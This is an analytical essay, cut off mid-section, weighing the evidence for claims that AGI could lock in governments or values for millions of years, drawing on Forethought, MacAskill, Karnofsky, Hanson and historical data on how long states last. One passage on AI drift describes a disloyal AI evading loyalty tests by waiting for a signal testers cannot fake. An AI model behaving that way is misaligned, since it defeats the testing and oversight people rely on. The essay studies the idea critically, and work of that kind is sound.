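# The evidence behind long-range claims about AI development and lock-in

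## Long-horizon claims about AI and what would count as evidence

Many arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on claims about the distant future: that AI systems will far exceed human ability, that they could keep a society's rulers or values in place for a very long time, and that choices people make now affect the outcome. A claim is a long-horizon assumption if it is about the world decades or more from now and nobody can check it before relying on it.

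One such claim is that AI could let a government, or a set of values, last for millions of years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that very fast AI progress would bring enormous change but could also let regimes entrench themselves and then last an extremely long time.

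Nobody can directly test claims that AGI could lead to lock-in, partly because they cover such long periods. There is also only one human civilisation, so researchers cannot compare copies of it with and without AGI. Nobody has yet built the kind of institution these claims describe. If a government did make itself permanent, the evidence would come too late to be useful, because people would already be living under it.

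There is also no record of similar predictions to rely on. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) writes that he knows of no data set of forecasts covering more than a century. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed the literature on AI's effects roughly 100 years or more from now. They listed lock-in alongside global catastrophe, extinction and other lasting changes, and judged it far from clear how large or long-lasting any of these effects would be.

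So the evidence has to be indirect, and how much it is worth depends a good deal on what exactly the claim is.

### What "lock-in" means

Social scientists have long used "lock-in" in a weak sense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of arguments about existential risk from AI, describes it as the processes through which choices, once established, become difficult to reverse because of sunk costs, organisational routines, the need to coordinate and sometimes accident. There is plenty of evidence for this kind of lock-in, but it lends little support to claims about millions of years, because a choice that is difficult to reverse could still be reversed within thirty years.

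Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a stronger definition. An important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability. Value lock-in applies this to the values of powerful actors. Before it, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The general definition also covers human extinction, as well as a case in which independent groups of space settlers leave in different directions and make global coordination permanently infeasible, even though what follows might be very varied.

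Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this definition because whether change is possible depends on who is trying to make it and what options they have. For example, an AI system guarding a constitution might have the power to amend it tomorrow but have been built never to want to. Ord's wording does not make clear whether that constitution is locked in. Under the uncertainty definition it is, because everyone can predict that it will stay. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) makes the same objection to any definition based on being unable to escape, because in some of the central cases the people in power could change their society but will not.

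The definition is imprecise because "notable" uncertainty and a "much smaller" set are matters of degree. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from other predictable, lasting effects of early events. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that the definition also fails to distinguish a society that rashly made its first guess permanent from one that has thought for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

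Lock-in, so defined, is also hard to find evidence for, because it is a change in probabilities, and nobody can observe a probability by inspecting a society on a given day. By "probability", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean roughly what a very well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours. That definition is clear enough to argue about, but nobody has data on those civilisations.

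### The five premises

A full argument that AI will lead to lock-in needs at least five steps:

1. Capability: AGI arrives.
2. Stable goals: AI systems can keep fixed goals over very long periods, even as they learn.
3. Dominance: some actor, or some group acting together, gains lasting control.
4. Motive: that actor wants to fix the outcome.
5. Persistence: nothing later undoes it, whether rebellion, natural disaster or an outside power.

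*AGI and Lock-in* assumes capability and, for its strongest conclusions, dominance. It argues at length for stable goals and persistence, and discusses motive in part of one section. It presents the preservation of information and the defence against disruption as solid, but is somewhat less certain that AI systems could be given the intended goals and would not drift from them. A reader could accept every argument in the paper and still need most of the case for capability, dominance and motive.

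If each of an argument's five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises can also understate the overall chance of lock-in, because the premises describe only one route to it. MacAskill points out that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each hold what they had indefinitely, with no single one in control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people fail to give AI systems the goals they intend, the more likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI systems, which might also be locked in.

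### Feasible and likely

A feasibility claim, which is about what actors could do if they wanted to and had the means, is easy to confuse with a claim about how likely something is to happen, particularly when it comes with a percentage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give at least a 20% probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, and they think its feasibility is more likely than not if one sets aside encounters with alien civilisations. Neither estimate is the probability that such a society will exist, and they note that they are mostly making claims about feasibility.

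MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have effects that persist for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole duration, and he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the gaps in his own earlier series about AI, Holden Karnofsky (2021) writes that even if some government could achieve lock-in, it might not. He calls himself "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

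Evidence that lock-in is feasible may be no use for showing that anyone will want it, and vice versa. Engineers can show that digital copies of a text survive for a very long time if someone keeps correcting the errors. This supports feasibility, but it is not evidence that anyone will want a permanent constitution. Many rulers have wanted permanence, which is evidence about motive but hardly evidence that permanence is achievable, since they failed to achieve it.

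Lock-in's feasibility and likelihood are questions of present or future fact, so observation and argument about the facts can help answer them. Whether a locked-in future would be good, or worth a given sacrifice to prevent, is a value judgement that facts alone do not settle.

### How to weigh indirect evidence

The basic tool for weighing evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls this the Bayes factor. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true changes the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Evidence with a ratio of 1.1 changes them to 1.1 to 9, or 10.9%. Much of the evidence people offer for or against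 long-horizon claims is of this second kind and should barely change anyone's mind.

Weak evidence can add up if the observations are independent. Ten such observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise a probability of 10% to about 22%. Ten essays that all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems store their goals are closer to one observation than to ten. The result also depends on the starting probability, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise 1% only to about 2%.

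The fact that no government has lasted a million years is not evidence about whether AGI would make such a government feasible. Governments have not existed for anything like that long, so the observation was certain either way, and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. How past governments ended is more informative. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could weaken or remove the threats that invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion pose to a government, and that past instability is therefore not strong evidence against future stability. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but still ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that flux can end, but whether history resembles a roulette wheel is disputed. Karnofsky thinks that competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least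 likely to remove. To the extent that he is right, the historical record is stronger evidence against lock-in.

For persistence the natural measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something which has lasted so far comes to an end. If the rate $r$ stays constant, the probability of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. An institution with a hazard rate of 1% a year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a millennium. Ord's estimate of the existential risk to humanity from natural causes, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. Held constant, even that rate leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. (They argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than humans are.)

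The same formula shows how little observation can establish here. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a hazard rate below about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Establishing that at the usual 95% confidence level would take a little over four million institution-years without a single collapse. A hundred states that had all survived the roughly 5,000 years of written history would supply half a million institution-years.

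All of this assumes a constant hazard rate, and defenders of lock-in can reasonably reply that the rate might fall. MacAskill describes rulers who secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty, and so on. Seventeen such steps would cover more than a million years, and if each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 17%. A ruler who instead faced a 10% risk every decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The dispute about persistence is therefore largely about whether the hazard rate would keep falling, which a rate measured on past governments does not settle.

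A measured rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. One could compare a state run by AI systems to dictatorships, religions, written constitutions or infrastructure. Each comparison gives a different hazard rate, and there is no neutral way to choose among them.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely occur. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Researchers often report it as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A forecaster can have one quality without the other. For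 example, someone who gives every event the average rate is well calibrated but discriminates no better than guessing. Measuring either quality takes a large number of forecasts with known outcomes, which is why Tarsney's missing data set matters.

### Which premises each kind of evidence can reach

| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Stable goals, dominance, persistence | Better at showing what is feasible than what is likely |
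| History of institutions and values | Dominance, motive, persistence | No past case involved AGI |
| Experiments and usage data | Stable goals, and some mechanisms behind persistence | Current systems, over short periods |
| Trends and models of AI progress | Capability | The trend has to continue beyond the data |
| Record of past forecasts | None directly; it bears on how far to trust forecasts about any of them | No data set reaches beyond a century |
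| Expert judgement | All five | Experts draw on the same evidence, so it is easy to count it twice |

Some work fits more than one row. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a mathematical model of people and an AI system that learn from one another's stated beliefs. If they trust each other enough, they repeatedly count the same evidence as it circulates among them, and the group settles permanently on a confident false belief. With 101 participants, it is enough for the humans and the AI to give each other's reports more than a tenth of full weight. This result is proved, so it is as certain as anything in the subject, but the proof applies only to the model. The paper also discusses forces that pull people away from lock-in, but leaves open how these interact with the feedback loop.

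The premise about capability is the easiest to check, because new data on AI progress come out every few months and a few years can be enough to show that a forecast was wrong. The premise about persistence is the hardest, because recorded history covers only a few thousand years and experiments on current AI systems cover far less. Claims about persistence over anything like a million years therefore rest almost entirely on theory.

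## Theoretical arguments that lock-in is feasible

*AGI and Lock-in* makes a detailed theoretical case that a society could persist for millions of years. It grew partly out of *Value lock-in notes*, an unfinished report in which the physicist Riedel (2021) claimed that if AGI with stable goals exists, it will be able to fix those goals permanently. Because that claim assumes stable goals, much of the later paper is about whether people could give AGI such goals in the first place.

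Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI of roughly human ability exists, and their argument does not require superintelligence. They ask what a group with ample resources could build if it wanted stability and was willing to spend them on it. The group would have to record its values, get AI systems to act on them indefinitely, and survive disasters and enemies.

### Recording the values

Written instructions can last for thousands of years, but they contain too little information to settle new questions. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technology raises. With AGI, an institution could store a mind instead of a text, such as an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders and learning what they meant by, say, "preserving democracy". Whenever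 a case was unclear, the institution would run the stored mind and ask it.

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware faults can change digits. Error correction protects against this through redundancy. If a computer keeps several copies of each digit and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of copies. The noisy-channel theorem from information theory shows that better codes can make errors in a long message arbitrarily rare while lengthening the message only by a constant factor. Similar methods can protect a calculation of $w$ operations using a number of operations proportional to $w \log w$, which is feasible even when $w$ is huge.

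For example, suppose each bit in a memory has a chance of $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ of flipping on any given day. A single unprotected bit then has about a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them to the majority once a day, a petabyte of data would pick up about two million errors in a billion years. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte survives without one. (Somebody still has to supply the power and replace the worn-out drives.)

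These results are mathematical, so a critic has to dispute their assumptions. They assume that the information is in discrete digits, as it is in almost all AI systems today, and that errors occur independently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the second assumption is reasonable for small hardware faults, but not for an event that affects the whole computer at once, such as a meteor strike.

### Getting AI systems to keep the values

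Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a correctly run program can still change an AI system's values. A system that helps run a society has to learn new facts and adapt to new conditions. If its goals sat in a separate module, learning might not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and AGI's values may be too. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI system could keep the goal of protecting democracy word for word while its idea of democracy changed.

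Someone also has to give the systems the right goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods. The systems' goals would not have to match the founders' values perfectly either, because founders might prefer an AI system that mostly shares their values to a long line of human successors who might not.

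To prevent drift, the paper proposes keeping power away from systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could frequently reset its working systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know. Systems that had to learn a lot would work under supervisors that learned less, and testers would run copies of them through simulated crises to see if they stayed loyal.

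A disloyal system could get past such tests by waiting for a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The paper suggests closer supervision whenever such a signal appears, along with tools for reading a system's internal computations. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop AGI that is transparent enough.

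If some argument corrupted every AI system exposed to it, the institution could shield its systems from that argument. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophy, and then technology. Values that would not survive examination might last if nobody examined them. Such a halt makes it much easier to argue that lock-in is feasible, because AI systems have little to learn in a society where nothing changes. But a society that stops inventing too early may never be able to leave Earth, and it has to be sure that no rival is still inventing.

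### Majority votes and shared faults

The paper also suggests letting many AI systems judge a question separately and then taking a majority vote. Suppose each of $n$ copies, where $n$ is odd, errs with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Now suppose that there is also a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every copy wrong together. The probability of a wrong decision becomes $0.01 + 0.99\,P_n$. With $p$ at 10%, the results are:

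| Copies | Independent errors only | With a 1% shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| 25 | about 1 in 6 million | 1.0% |

The shared fault keeps the error rate at 1% or higher, however many copies there are. Without it, going from 5 copies to 25 would make errors tens of thousands of times rarer. At a 1% error rate, if every such error were irreversible, an institution would have only a 37% chance of making a hundred decisions without an irreversible error.

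The argument therefore depends most on errors being independent, which is much more plausible for cosmic rays that flip bits than for AI systems that judge arguments. Copies of one system have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Resetting them doesn't help, because the original has the same weakness. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using votes to guard only against drift that is effectively random, and giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. Greater differences would make the errors more independent, but would also make the voters less faithful records of the founders' values.

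An institution that relies on copies of an AI has other defences against faults the copies share. Less-informed copies could question better-informed ones, and different copies could be given the same evidence in different orders. Disagreement between the copies would alert the institution to a problem. Neither method would catch a weakness that led every copy to the same wrong answer regardless of what it knew or the order in which it learned it.

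### Disasters and rivals

The same assumption matters for physical survival. Suppose an institution keeps everything it needs at five sites, each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and the institution replaces a failed site within a day. If failures are independent, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is working at every moment for a billion years. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that a single event destroys all five sites, the institution has practically no chance of lasting that long.

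Few natural events could end lock-in in an AI civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up dust that blocks sunlight for years. An AI civilisation could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy, and diseases would not affect it. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution would have to leave Earth to last longer than that. This part of the case rests on known physics and is hard to dispute for timescales of millions of years.

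The argument that rivals could not overthrow a dominant institution assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. It could assign an AI system to watch every person, although the paper describes this as far more than necessary. In 2022, renting eight chips that together might match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people full-time would cost around $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. The paper predicts that computing will become much cheaper, and a hundredfold fall in price would reduce the annual cost to $7 trillion.

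A less demanding approach would be to control only weapons of mass destruction, the rise of any comparable power and unauthorised departures into space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main uncertainty about this approach is cybersecurity, because if power were very centralised, a single hack exploiting a shared fault might do worldwide damage.

In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that their arguments about storage and defence "seem solid", though this covers only how an institution could keep dominance, not how it could gain it. They are less sure about drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they "don't have arguments that knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability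 for millions of years on Earth, because a society could stagnate completely for that long. They put the chance that a trillion years of stability is feasible at 20% or more, since that would also require space travel and might bring encounters with aliens.

### Would a society end up in a stable state anyway?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one, given enough time. If the yearly chance is $p$, the probability of having entered by year $t$ is $1-(1-p)^t$. At 0.1% a year, this is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.3% after 5,000. Karnofsky makes the related point that a society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

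The result depends on the yearly chance of entering a stable state staying fixed. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the yearly chances add up to only about 0.2 over all of time, and the probability of ever entering a stable state is $1-e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. Entry is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. The chance might well fall, for example if people build safeguards against takeovers, but nobody has data on whether it would or how fast.

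Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a partial answer. They argue that if stable states that once seemed possible become permanently very unlikely, society has already stabilised to some degree. In the 18% example, society has settled into staying open in the remaining 82% of futures. This fits their definition of lock-in, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a constitution that reliably prevents dictatorship would count as well as a permanent dictatorship. It is then nearly certain only that some feature of society will one day be predictable.

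The argument also depends on the assumption that societies never leave a stable state, so it cannot support the premise that such states persist. If a society instead had a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a stable state and a 0.01% yearly chance of leaving it, the society would spend about 91% of its time in stable states, but each would last only 10,000 years on average.

### Objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality alone would not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

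His examples of firms and nations are weaker than his example of software. Firms and nations change partly because new people with their own goals keep joining them, which would not happen in an institution staffed by copies of one AI system. But a program often stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though every digit of it is intact. Error correction cannot prevent this. To address it, *AGI and Lock-in* relies on resets and testing and, if those fail, on stopping the surroundings from changing.

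Hanson is also sceptical that anyone would take over the world. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing permanent control, and he considers it unlikely. In that scenario, a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else combined. Karnofsky was least sure about whether competition would end. In November 2021 he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report backed it up. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it does little to settle whether competition would end because it assumes a dominant institution.

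Karnofsky describes three ways military competition could end, though he offers them only as possibilities. Whoever first automates science might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to encroach on one another. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. He thinks most of his wider argument about this century's importance would hold without lock-in.

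Continued competition could still lead to lock-in. Hanson distinguishes a takeover from a process in which competition gradually selects the values that are best at spreading. Karnofsky points out that the results of such a process might be predictable in important ways, with the most ambitious and aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy. If so, Hanson's objection counts against lock-in by a ruler who chooses the future's values, but not against lock-in that nobody chose.

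Early choices matter less if everyone who thinks carefully for long enough reaches similar moral conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this convergence could happen. Their claim that institutions could preserve many different sets of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to look into certain questions. The prospect of convergence therefore does little to ease worries about dictators, who may be willing to ban philosophy. MacAskill doubts that convergence would be enough. According to the forum post *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the third essay in his series argues that humanity could very possibly miss the narrow range of futures that are close to the best.

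Contact with aliens would limit lock-in too. Hanson expects competition from other civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is not at issue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are what would most likely disrupt an otherwise stable society over such periods. They also mention unforeseen physical events, since scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years. Both points weaken claims about trillions of years much more than claims about millions. An unforeseen source of drift would be more serious, because it could appear at any time.

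### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* answers the objection that the effects of present choices will wash out over time, with extinction as the only exception. He argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here, so its value also depends on how ours compares with the one that would replace it.

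His section on institutions run by AGI largely summarizes *AGI and Lock-in*, and Karnofsky had cited Riedel's notes for the claim that error correction could make societies extremely stable. The agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent works would be.

The essay adds its own routes to lock-in, some of which need less dominance. Two countries could give their military and police AI systems the goal of enforcing a treaty between them. People could design new beings, including their own descendants, to share the prevailing values. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to be loyal would not need surveillance. Groups that claimed star systems early might hold them indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. But treaties and designed loyalty still depend on goals staying fixed, and holding star systems depends on defenders keeping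 their advantage through every later invention. MacAskill notes that defenders' past advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

MacAskill also says more about likelihood than *AGI and Lock-in* does. He cites Metaculus forecasts that give a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In his forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, starts within ten years. These numbers bear on the premise about capability. For the premise about motive, he argues that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and that people who expected to live indefinitely would have more reason to hold on to power.

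His idea that rulers could use each period in power to secure a longer one works only if the risk of failure keeps shrinking. Rulers who face a 10% risk of losing power at every step will eventually lose it, however long the steps become. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each step, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. The argument about stable states uses the same mathematics, but there a shrinking yearly chance made lock-in less likely.

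A reader who replied to MacAskill's post made a simpler argument: changes in technology, economies and populations cause much of the change in values and institutions, and they will slow greatly after a period of explosive growth, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This avoids speculation about particular technologies, but it only supports a slowdown, which may fall short of permanence. If an institution's chance of ending each year fell from 1% to 0.01%, it would still last only 10,000 years on average.

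Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, doubted that one culture could dominate many star systems. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so distant settlements would be out of touch for long periods and would change in different ways. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that settlements with perfectly stable values would not need to keep in touch. The argument then depends entirely on stable goals, and with a great many settlements those goals would have to be extraordinarily stable. If each of 1,000 settlements independently had a 1% chance of drifting, at least one would almost certainly drift. Extra copies help in a majority vote, where the others can outvote one bad copy, but they increase the danger if a single settlement with different values could attack the rest.

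MacAskill's case also depends on the present being unusually open to change. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats this as contentious, along with his claim that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. Arguments about what AGI could do cannot settle either point, because both are partly claims about how societies have behaved so far.

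### How far an argument without observations can go

The theoretical arguments show that a million-year institution would break no known law of physics, and they propose a solution to each problem their proponents have thought of. Nobody has tested these solutions by building such an institution. The arguments are still useful because many people's first reaction is that something must make it impossible, and the usual candidates (death, decaying records, natural disasters) turn out to have plausible solutions.

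The lack of any known credible objection to total stability is weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding no such objection by now is 90% if stable goals are feasible and 60% if they are not. The second figure is high because few people have looked and there is no AGI to examine. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50% only to 60%. The ratio would be higher if a longer and more determined search still found no objection.

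These calculations also depend on assumptions that could be wrong. In the petabyte example, the chance of any error in a billion years was about 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance that one of the assumptions is badly wrong, the overall risk could be as high as about 5%, and using more copies would not reduce it. Lowering that figure would require testing the assumptions. The assumption of stable goals is the easiest to test because researchers can already measure drift in current AI models, though only over short periods.

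## Historical evidence on how long institutions and values last

The theoretical case for lock-in depends on the assumption that AI could remove the causes of earlier governments' collapse. Researchers can measure how quickly those governments fell, and whether the ones that survived their early years became less likely to fall as they aged. This affects the premise about persistence because an institution lasts far longer if its hazard rate (the risk of collapse at a given age) keeps falling than if it levels off.

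### The lifespans of states

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023) collected the start and end dates of hundreds of premodern states and estimated, for each age, the risk that a state of that age would end soon afterwards. If age makes no difference, the risk is the same in year 1 as in year 100.

BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by members of the team, describes the two samples. One contained 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, taken from the team's Mortality of States dataset (MOROS). The other contained 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both, the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes.

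In humans, the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so few people live past 100. The risk for states stops rising, so a few can last much longer than the average of about 200 years. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, about one state in 150 would last 1,000 years, but practically none would last 10,000.

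The most important finding for lock-in is that a state's risk of ending did not fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on societal collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's idea that the longer human projects and civilisations have lasted, the longer they can be expected to last. The data on states show no sign of this, but they contain little information about very old states, because at a risk of 0.5% a year, only about six of the 324 states would reach the age of 800.

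Smaller studies have found other patterns. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, reports that Samuel Arbesman found a constant risk in an analysis of 42 empires. Kemp also reports that a study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifespans followed a power law. A power law would mean that old dynasties were safer than young ones, but 22 cases are too few to establish that, and one of Scheffer's co-authors says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also finds a constant risk, using data that Kemp compiled.

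All these results depend on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp's dataset includes total collapses, changes of ruling family, and changes of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. A society's values can easily survive a change of ruling family, and imperial government in China outlasted many dynasties. A state can also survive while its values change. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says that the societies which came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process", which would make their longevity poor evidence for value lock-in.

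### States missing from the record

Historical data may understate how often young states collapsed, because many short-lived ones left no record. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) notes that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left too little for archaeologists to find. Historians may also treat a brief government, such as the eleven-year Commonwealth of England, as an uprising or an interruption. The Seshat database mostly samples at one-century intervals, so it can miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

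Wand tests whether missing states alone could explain the pattern. His model assumes that the real hazard rate is a constant, $\lambda_s$, and that a state which lasted $t$ years has a probability of $1-e^{-\lambda_p t}$ of entering the data. The number of recorded states with lifespan $t$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda_s t}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_p t}\right).$$

For example, suppose states last 150 years on average and $\lambda_p$ is 0.01. A state that lasted 20 years has an 18% chance of entering the data, and one that lasted 300 years has a 95% chance. The recorded states will have lasted 210 years on average. Their risk of ending will seem to start at zero and climb to about nine-tenths of its true level by the age of 200, even though the true risk is constant.

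Wand compared his model with Scheffer's using the AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On the MOROS data the scores differed by about 1.1, which is negligible. On the Seshat data Scheffer's model did somewhat better. Wand's result makes the finding that states age much less secure, though he does not claim to have refuted it. The choice between the models makes little difference to the case for lock-in, because in both of them old states face a constant risk of ending.

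Some long-lived states are missing too. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. They include the Venetian Empire and the Papal States. Venice and the Papal States each lasted roughly a thousand years by the usual dates. The team also limited its study to premodern states, partly because measuring a state's lifespan requires knowing when the state ended, as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains. A sample chosen this way could not include a permanent state even if one existed.

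### Rulers and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan, who has studied whether a totalitarian regime could become permanent, observes in Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that such regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders made them less totalitarian.

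A ruler who did not age would be much harder to remove if succession is the main weakness, but estimates of the effect differ. Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his programme to make himself immortal had worked. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed when 80,000 Hours put this figure to him. He had analysed how long dictators stay in power, which is about 12 years on average. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* reports his estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years, because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

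These two views imply very different annual risks of losing power. An average of 16 years in power corresponds to a constant risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, a ruler would have less than a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years, roughly the time between Stalin's death in 1953 and the interview. Caplan's 80% implies a risk of about 0.3% a year.

Stalin was not an average dictator, which may explain part of the gap. Sandberg found that dictators face a high risk at first, which falls as they remove their competitors and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. By 1953 Stalin had long since removed his. A comment under *Against immortality*, a forum post about life extension, objects that the average is the wrong thing to measure. If, say, 2% of dictators could hold on for over 1,000 years, data on past dictators would probably be too sparse to reveal it. If the other 98% ruled for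 12 years each, the average would be over 30 years, and the 2% would account for more than 60% of all years of dictatorial rule.

Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medicine may be keeping dictators alive longer, or they may have become better at avoiding removal. Only the second explanation would suggest that modern methods of control are working.

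### Traces of old values

Economists use persistence studies to look for the effects of distant events in present-day data. A typical study tests whether some feature of many places centuries ago predicts incomes or attitudes there now. For example, Nathan Nunn found in a 2008 study that African countries that lost more people to the slave trades are poorer today.

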